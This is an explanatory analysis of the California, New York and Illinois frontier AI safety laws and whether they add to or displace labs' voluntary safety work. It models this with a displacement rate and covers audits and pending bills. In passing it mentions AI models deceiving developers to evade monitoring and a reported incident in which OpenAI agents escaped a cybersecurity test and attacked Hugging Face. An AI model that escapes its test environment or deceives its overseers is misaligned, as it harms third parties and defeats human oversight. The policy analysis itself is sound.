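# Do state AI safety laws add to or replace what AI labs do voluntarily?

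## What do the state laws require, and what were labs already doing?

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose systems near the leading edge of what developers can build. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on how the largest developers of these models must manage catastrophic risk. The laws share most of their wording. Each requires a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, to report on a model's risks at release, and to notify the state of serious incidents. Congress has passed no equivalent. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

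Some of the companies covered by these laws were already publishing safety plans and test results voluntarily, which makes the laws' effect hard to measure. A lab might continue all its earlier work and add whatever is newly required. Or it might do only what the law requires and drop its other efforts, in which case the law adds less safety work than its text suggests. How much this matters depends on how many of the requirements were new.

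### Voluntary practice before 2026

The broadest promise came in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nobody could enforce these commitments, though a company that missed the deadline risked some bad press.

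Three voluntary safety policies set the pattern. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The policies use different terms but work in much the same way. The lab names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help towards building a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model crosses the threshold for that capability, the lab promises to put stronger safeguards in place before release, such as tighter security around the model's weights or filters on its answers.

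The labs chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results. They could also rewrite their policies at any time. OpenAI did so in April 2025, adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So what labs did voluntarily in 2025 may not show what they would have kept doing without the laws.

Labs also published system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe how it performed in testing. OpenAI and Anthropic published them for their major releases. These cards included results on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and sometimes the findings of outside evaluators. Other labs were less consistent. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card some weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card and published one in August.

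The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with a finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. By the legislators' own account, then, the laws were meant to hold the leading developers to what they were already doing and to bring the others up to it.

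EU rules further complicate the baseline, because several labs already had European obligations on the same subjects, in places stricter, when California's law took effect. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is optional, but the Act is binding, so Meta, which declined to sign, has to show compliance some other way. The Code covers incident reports, independent outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. The EU has expected signatories to follow it since August 2025, a year before enforcement began. Work that a lab started in early 2026 may therefore be as much a response to EU rules as to California's law.

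### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The year before, he had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts instead. SB 53 tries to carry out the recommendations in their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

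**Who is covered.** A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties.

**Which risks.** The law concerns catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done one of a few things:

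- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Much of what labs call safety work, such as protecting children or reducing biased answers, falls outside this definition, so a lab could cut it without breaking SB 53.

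**The published framework.** A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework covering ten topics. The topics include the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets the topics but lets the developer decide how to address them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary policies.

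The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer may still weaken its framework under these rules.

Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement, so the duty may change very little for labs that already wrote thorough system cards.

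**Internal use.** Labs use their own models to write code and run experiments, often well before releasing them to the public. A large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the assessments public.

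**Incident reports.** A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The list of critical safety incidents is short:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
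- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can arise before anyone is harmed. The list does not include a theft of model weights that injures nobody. The EU Code, by contrast, requires serious cybersecurity breaches, including weight theft, to be reported within five days, according to Kodama and Chen.

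**Whistleblowers.** Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use contracts, policies or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and they may report to the state Attorney General and federal authorities, among others. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general whistleblower law, which is older than SB 53, already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute. Since a lab now breaches SB 53 if it departs from its own framework, the older law also protects employees who report those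 departures.

**False statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

**Penalties.** A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report breaks the law without risking this fine. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue,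 and for the leading labs it is far less. An earlier version of the bill capped penalties at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly committee lists both provisions among the concessions the bill's sponsors made to opponents.

The biggest legal change in the act is probably the penalty for labs that break their own frameworks. Before 2026, a lab could miss a commitment in its safety policy and face only criticism. Now the commitments in its framework are legally binding, although the lab decides how many to include.

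### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they bring the act into line with California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

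The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definitions and its ten framework topics almost word for word. It departs from SB 53 in these ways:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.
- The clock for incident reports is 72 hours, running from the point at which the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts enough for a reasonable belief.
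- A second or later violation can cost up to $3 million.
- A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.
- That office can write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements.

The amended act has no whistleblower section and does not require an audit. An earlier version of the bill did require an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of that requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Another bill in the New York State Senate would bring back a yearly check by an outside verifier.

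Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act begins to apply on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028. It combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and $3 million cap on penalties. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither of the other states does. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states.

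Neither the lab nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the lab has published under the act, then reports on whether the lab substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A lab that fails to hold an audit faces the same penalties as one that fails to publish a framework.

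The auditor checks compliance. A lab that sets a lax threshold in its framework and sticks to it can pass the audit, since the act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the threshold was sensible. Even so, an outside auditor with access to internal records could notice that a lab has quietly stopped doing something it promised, which a reader of its website could not. According to the NYU centre, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the tech industry's lobbying against the Illinois bill.

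Lawyers and policy analysts now treat the three acts as variants of one model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to a common regulatory template, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three under the headings of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A lab that has written a framework for California has already done nearly all the writing the other two require, so the later laws mainly add faster reports, state filings and, from 2028, an audit.

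### Which duties were new

The table compares each duty with what the largest labs did before 2026. Sorting the duties takes some judgement because the labs' practices differed so much.

| Duty | Before 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common practice |
| Face penalties for departing from it | New |
| Publish and justify changes within 30 days | Practised by some labs |
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | Common practice |
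| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk tests at release | Practised by some labs |
| Send the state regular summaries of internal-use risk | New |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | New |
| Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous channel | Practised by some labs |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | New as a specific duty |
| Commission and publish a yearly compliance audit (Illinois only) | New |

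Some of these placements are debatable. General consumer-protection law already forbade deceptive commercial claims, so the ban on false statements makes an existing rule more specific. Anthropic had already promised in its policy to have an outside party review its procedural compliance about once a year. That covers much of what an Illinois audit requires, but Anthropic had no duty to publish the reviewer's report. Some labs had begun to assess the risks of internal use before any state asked them to, but the requirement to send the results to a government office on a schedule is new. The duty to report incidents to an American state was also new, though signatories of the EU Code had already taken on a similar task.

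Publishing a framework, the best-known duty, was therefore the least new. The laws mostly added reporting to government and legal consequences for broken promises. A lab like Anthropic, with a long-standing policy and detailed system cards, would probably have done most of its 2026 compliance work anyway. Labs that had published late or in little detail had to do much more to comply. A single figure for SB 53's effect on labs would hide this difference.

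### Additive, substitutive and relabelled work

A law is *additive* if the safety work it requires comes on top of the voluntary work a lab would have done anyway. It is *substitutive* if it causes the lab to cut other safety work, so that total effort rises by less than the law requires, or falls. *Relabelling* occurs when a voluntary practice becomes mandatory and the lab does exactly what it did before, as when a lab that used to publish a system card by choice now publishes the same card under SB 53.

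The *displacement rate* puts a number on substitution:

displacement rate = voluntary safety work lost because of the law ÷ new work the law compels

A rate of 0 means that all the new work adds to what the lab was already doing, and a rate of 1 means that lost voluntary work cancels out all the new work. Above 1, the lab does less in total than it would have done with no law. The rate is negative when a law leads a lab to do more voluntary work than before, which is called *crowding in*.

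In an invented example, a lab would do 100 units of safety work in a year without any law, where a unit could be a staff-week. A new law requires 20 units of work. The lab was already doing 14 of those, so 6 are new. Because of the law, the lab also cuts 3 units of other safety work, perhaps because the people who used to run extra tests now write reports for the state. The displacement rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, so the law is partly substitutive, but total effort still rises to 100 + 6 − 3 = 103 units.

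For the same lab, comparing voluntary work before and after the law gives a very different answer, mostly because some of that work is relabelled as mandatory. After the law takes effect, the lab records 20 units of mandatory work and 83 of voluntary work. Voluntary work has fallen by 17 units, but the lab still does 14 of them, which now count as mandatory, and has dropped 3. Someone who compares only the totals might divide 17 by 20 and conclude that 85% of the required work replaced voluntary work.

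The baseline has to be the *counterfactual*, meaning what the lab would have done over the same period without the law. Last year's total is a poor substitute. Suppose the lab did 100 units of safety work last year but was already going to cut back to 90 this year because of competition or a tight budget. If the law adds the same 6 units and removes the same 3, the lab ends up at 93. A before-and-after comparison shows a drop of 7 and makes the law look harmful, even though it raised the total by 3. Such a comparison can also make a law look too good. Safety teams at the big labs were growing before 2026, and a law could easily get credit for growth that would have happened anyway.

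The rate also becomes unstable when the law compels little that is new. If a lab was already doing 19 of the 20 required units, the law adds only 1. If the lab then cuts 3 units elsewhere, the displacement rate is 3, even though the net loss is only 2 units in 100. For the labs that did the most before the law, the change in the total is more informative.

None of these numbers measures protection, so a total of 103 could leave the public better or worse protected than before, depending on what the units were. The 3 units that the lab gave up might have been a duplicate test that nobody read, or the one experiment that would have caught a model deceiving its developers. The 6 new units might be form-filling, or they might include the incident report that gets a warning to the authorities in time. The 14 relabelled units could become more valuable with no extra effort, because a lab that faces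 a penalty for dropping a safeguard has a reason to keep it in a bad quarter.

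## Are these laws fixed checklists, or do they leave room for more?

The California, New York and Illinois acts leave a lab plenty of room to do more. None of them forbids extra tests, fuller reports or stronger security. All three mainly require a lab to write a safety plan and follow it, and the lab decides most of what the plan contains.

Supporters of the acts go further and argue that they will raise total safety effort. Their case has four steps:

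1. The acts permit any amount of extra safety work.
2. Most duties ask a lab to describe its own approach, so a lab with high standards can comply by writing down what it does.
3. A legal floor, meaning a minimum that firms may exceed, stops labs from quietly dropping what they already do.
4. The floor also binds rivals, so a lab gives up less of its competitive position by doing more.

The points about permission and self-description concern the text of the acts and are mostly correct. The points about backsliding and rivals are predictions about how companies will behave. Anthropic made both predictions when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It wrote that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", and that the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic stood to gain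 from the law because it already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, so it would have less to change than many competitors.

### Freedom to do more

Labs were just as free to do more than these laws require in 2025, before the requirements existed, so that freedom cannot by itself explain any rise in effort. But because the state acts name no tests, they don't push labs to give up better ones. If an act required a particular set of biology questions, a lab with a better test would have to run both or give up its own, and some labs would give up their own.

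A lab needs some other reason to do more than the law requires. It may fear what its model could do, being sued, or losing staff who care about safety. The acts strengthen these motives a little because published frameworks let customers, journalists and job applicants compare labs, but this effect depends on people reading the frameworks.

Labs do sometimes go beyond the legal minimum. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a web page introducing her bill to strengthen SB 53, it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold for a report to the state. She adds that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from the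 companies' voluntary reports. So labs kept disclosing incidents that SB 53 may not have required them to report. This is weak evidence that the law adds to voluntary efforts rather than replacing them, because the victim of an attack can also disclose it, and OpenAI may have had little chance of keeping this one quiet.

### What type of regulation are these acts?

In their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*, the scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sort rules by the point at which the government steps in. A dairy makes a simple example:

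- **Prescriptive** regulation, which they call technology-based, sets the steps. The dairy must heat its milk to 72°C for 15 seconds.
- **Performance-based** regulation sets the result. The milk may contain no more than a certain number of bacteria, and the dairy can achieve that however it likes.
- **Management-based** regulation makes the dairy do the planning. It must work out where contamination could get in, write down how it will prevent this, and follow its own plan.

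Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation suits industries whose firms differ a lot and whose results are hard for a regulator to measure. Frontier AI fits that description because labs build different models for different uses, and nobody can measure in advance how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. A performance rule would need such a measure, while regulators writing a prescriptive rule would have to agree on which tests and safeguards work, and the answer keeps changing.

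Anthropic came to a similar view of its own voluntary policy, early versions of which listed specific controls for each level of model capability. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says that such a list proved too rigid for future models, and that it would rather specify what a developer should have to argue about the remaining risk. A company that writes its own rules has an interest in keeping them flexible, but a rigid list would be at least as serious a problem for a legislature.

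The table puts each main duty in the type that fits it best.

| Duty | Type | What the lab still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Management-based | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Prescriptive | How much testing lies behind the report |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Management-based | What to assess and, within reason, how often to report |
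| Report critical safety incidents | Prescriptive | Very little |
| Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous channel | Prescriptive | How the channel works |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Performance-based | How it checks its statements |
| Hire an outside auditor every year (Illinois only) | Prescriptive | Which auditor to hire |

A few of these duties could fit in another category. The transparency report, for example, has a fixed list of contents, but its risk summaries depend on the lab's own framework. Still, the prescriptive duties mostly concern who must tell whom, and by when. The acts rely on the lab's own plan for how to make a model safe.

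None of the acts sets a performance standard for models. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required labs to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) noted in its November 2025 critique, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The amended act has no such rule.

### Where the checklist worry is right

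Parts of SB 53 work like a checklist. A compliance team can go down the ten framework topics and write something under each, then check off the facts that a transparency report must contain and the deadlines for incident reports. A lab gets no legal credit for doing more than these duties require, such as reporting an incident in two days instead of fifteen.

SB 53 names almost no specific safeguards, so the worry about fixed checklists is mistaken for that part of the law. A legislative digest in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 813* summarizes the main duty as publishing a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a set of topics, including how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If those standards rise, a lab has to reconsider what it writes at its yearly review, although it may still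 explain that it does not follow them.

The main weakness of these laws is that a lab can promise very little. ARI argues that a company could satisfy SB 53 by announcing that it thinks these risks are unimportant and makes almost no effort to deal with them. That fits the Assembly committee's description of the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company that wrote this would embarrass itself and might alarm its customers, but it probably wouldn't break the law by having a poor plan. New York requires a framework to describe each topic "in detail", which makes a thin document riskier but doesn't prevent a lab from describing weak safeguards in detail.

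Defenders of SB 53 see this openness as a way to learn. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In their account, SB 53 has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, so that later laws can rest on better information. On this view, even a weak framework is useful because lawmakers can see that it is weak.

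### Can a lab still drop a safeguard?

A legal minimum would be most useful when a lab is under pressure and looking for things to cut. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce. Before 2026, a lab could stop running a test without telling anyone. Now, if the test is in its framework, the lab must keep running it or publish a new framework and explain the change.

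But a lab can publish a new framework whenever it likes. ARI points out that a company can drop a commitment simply by updating its policy, even if that makes the public less safe. Each lab's minimum standard is therefore whatever it last published. SB 53 makes it harder to cut a safeguard in secret, but this protection depends on someone noticing the change and challenging it.

It is even harder to catch a lab that breaks its framework without announcing it. ARI says that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned about this. Its "trust but verify" principle paired industry expertise with robust, independent ways to check safety claims. The legislature adopted the first part of that principle more fully than the second. The state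 does get incident reports and internal-use summaries, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's office is monitoring compliance, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. But no outsider has a regular duty to check a lab's internal records against its framework.

The penalty for departing from a framework also covers only the safeguards written into that framework. Anthropic deliberately keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy short and deals with extra legal requirements in separate documents. In the policy, it promises, among other things, a risk report every three to six months and unredacted copies of each report for at least 200 employees. Those promises go beyond what California requires, and the penalty does not cover them unless Anthropic's compliance framework repeats them. California's ban on materially false statements might still apply to a lab that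 abandoned a practice but kept telling the public that it followed it.

Anthropic's prediction about backsliding is therefore partly right. SB 53 makes it harder for a lab to abandon a commitment it has put in its framework. The law gives much less protection to other voluntary work, and almost none to work on risks that aren't catastrophic.

### Does a floor under rivals make extra work cheaper?

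Safety work can make a lab lose its lead. If one lab spends an extra month testing a model and its rival does not, customers may go to the rival. A law that required both labs to do the extra month of testing would remove that disadvantage, and might make the careful lab more willing to add another week voluntarily.

A legal minimum relieves competitive pressure on a lab's extra safety work only if it makes a rival do more than it already does. In an invented example, a careful lab does 100 units of safety work a year and its rival does 60. A minimum of 50 would leave the gap at 40 units, because both labs already exceed it. A minimum of 80 would make the rival add 20 units, which would halve the gap.

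How much SB 53's minimum requirements ease competitive pressure on Anthropic depends on the rival. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. The law therefore gives Anthropic little relief from pressure by those three companies, but more from pressure by a developer that had been publishing late or in little detail.

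The level playing field is also limited to disclosure, which is what Anthropic specifically said would become mandatory. Writing reports costs money, but it costs more to delay a release, refuse profitable uses of a model, or give safety researchers computing power that could have gone into a stronger model. No state act sets a minimum for any of these measures, so a rival can comply with all three acts while spending very little on safeguards, as long as it describes them honestly.

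Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI standards, described the competitive pressure on companies in December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect. White reported him saying that companies largely do not follow some basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". Adler was speaking in support of a stricter bill, so he had reason to stress the problem. His account suggests that SB 53 had not removed the pressure, but it does not show whether the pressure would have been worse without the law.

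### Promises that depend on rivals

Two labs have written their competitors into their safety policies. These clauses give a law its most direct route to crowding in.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it describes a real collective-action problem, for which the usual remedy is a law that binds everyone.

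Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
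- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. Again, it will delay as needed.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If strong evidence shows that a rival's measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match or beat it. It will not necessarily delay anything.

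A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. The promise to match a better safeguard has no such condition, so it can apply to any model.

This is also the promise SB 53 can most easily trigger. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen. SB 53 supplies some of that information by making Anthropic's large rivals publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Suppose SB 53 requires 6 new units of work from Anthropic, and a rival's newly published framework then prompts Anthropic to copy a safeguard that takes 3 more. The law did not require the copying, so voluntary work has risen by 3 and the displacement rate is −3 ÷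 6, or −0.5.

The effect may be smaller in practice. Published frameworks may be vague, and SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong and what counts as a significant effort. It might also have copied a useful idea that was easy to adopt even if it hadn't promised to.

Anthropic's promise for when competitors have strong safeguards could do much more, because it commits Anthropic to delay. But it requires strong evidence about every competitor at that level, and one careless developer can stop it from applying. The present acts are unlikely to produce that evidence, because they require labs to describe their safeguards but not to make them strong, and their framework duties do not apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less. Anthropic's preferred remedy is more demanding, since third parties would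 decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic also makes a promise that applies when it is ahead, but a law that treats all large labs alike does not obviously give it a lead.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets the lab loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

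A law could prevent that adjustment by requiring the rival to keep comparable safeguards. OpenAI would then have no grounds to use the clause, and safety work it might have cut would continue. Compared with what would have happened without the law, this too is crowding in, even though outsiders would see no change. SB 53 does not require comparable safeguards. A rival could release a high-risk model with weak safeguards, say so in its framework, and still comply. OpenAI could still cite that release as grounds for an adjustment, but it would have to publish and justify the change if its compliance framework included the affected safeguards.

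Both clauses therefore depend on what rivals do to reduce risk. A law that improves only rivals' reporting helps Anthropic find safeguards to copy, but it does little to stop OpenAI from using its clause.

A binding regime could also let labs do less of some work without reducing safety. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights very strongly against theft once models can automate research. It adds that developers under a credible shared regime would not need to treat one another as potential thieves. If labs then spent less on guarding against one another, the displacement rate would count the reduction as lost safety work, even though the public might be no worse off.

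### Audits and voluntary auditors

Several legal provisions would address gaps in the argument that state laws add to what labs do voluntarily, and California has already considered or adopted some of them. SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year starting in January 2026. According to the California Legislature's text, developers would also have had to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward, and give it to the Attorney General on request.

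A compliance audit, such as the one Illinois will require, mainly helps keep labs from backsliding. It does much less to relieve competitive pressure, because a rival with a weak framework can still pass.

California's SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations, but no lab has to use one. The state has until May 1, 2027 to set the criteria for approving them. The legislature approved the bill on August 31, 2026 (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). By mid-September the governor had signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026), and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists SB 813 as current law.

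A lab that chooses to be audited gets some help in court if it is later sued over harm from its AI. Moses describes the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lab's liability. This gives labs a reason to go beyond the minimum, whereas SB 53 only permits them to. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, because no court has yet weighed such an audit. A lab that is confident of winning lawsuits anyway would gain little, and one with something to hide could decline to be audited.

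A second California law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register from 2029 and to meet standards for independence and reporting. It does not require labs to hire auditors either.

### The December 2026 bills

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would bring much larger changes. Their texts may change a good deal once legislative work begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Moses notes that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January unless lawmakers use a faster route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

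AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 in these ways:

- The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
- Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition of an incident would cover the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026.
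- The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident.
- A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue.

The evaluators would address ARI's complaint about verification. Because the state assigns them, a lab could not choose a lenient one, and they could notice a dropped safeguard long before a yearly auditor would. The new definition matters for competition because a well-funded rival with few sales could no longer avoid the heavier duties. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that AB 1 would cover more developers by lowering the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. He supports the bill but expects some technical fixes.

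AB 1 would also make the law more prescriptive. SB 53 requires a lab to say whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk, while AB 1 would require the assessment itself and set when it must happen. The requirement would still be loose, and a lab that already tests before internal use would mostly be relabelling work it already does.

SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, labs would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify those reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that labs could devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap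 Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the state's emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz writes that the bill would also set a minimum that labs must spend on safety and security, and make them wait before using new models for AI research.

A spending minimum is the clearest legal floor in any of these bills, and it could bind rivals where SB 53 does not. Its effect depends on the level. If a lab already gives 8% of its computing power to safety, a 5% minimum would change nothing, while a 12% minimum would force a real increase. A lab could also relabel more of its ordinary product work as safety, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. The evaluators would have to decide which work counts.

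The cap on self-improvement could also help by reducing what a lab gives up to do safety work. A large part of that sacrifice is computing power the lab could otherwise use to build a stronger model. If the law stops the lab from putting more computing power into self-improvement, the lab gives up less by assigning some to safety researchers. It could still use the spare capacity to serve paying customers, which may be why the bill pairs the cap with a minimum.

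The monthly reports would also help measure displacement. If a lab met a new spending requirement in one area of safety by cutting another, a detailed breakdown might show the cut.

These bills also weaken ARI's objection that SB 53 lacks a way to keep up with the technology. ARI was judging the law as a model for Congress, which can take years to amend a statute. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, as ARI acknowledges, and it is considering a major revision of SB 53 fourteen months after the governor signed the original.

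### Would federal preemption limit labs too?

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state law. In its simplest form, it restricts only the states. The ten-year moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, and the Senate struck out that July, would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Labs would still have been free to do more, such as publish a framework or run any test they liked, but they would not have faced a legal penalty under the state acts for breaking their own commitments, or had any assurance that rivals must disclose theirs. The result would be the same if the federal government persuaded a court to strike down the state acts.

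Other proposals would put federal duties on labs. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on the approach California, New York and Illinois share. Labs could still do extra safety work under such a framework unless Congress took the unusual step of forbidding it. If the framework replaced the state acts with similar duties, labs would have much the same minimum duties as now. If it also blocked stricter state rules, it could rule out Illinois's audit and the California bills, leaving labs to decide whether to adopt outside evaluators and spending minimums.

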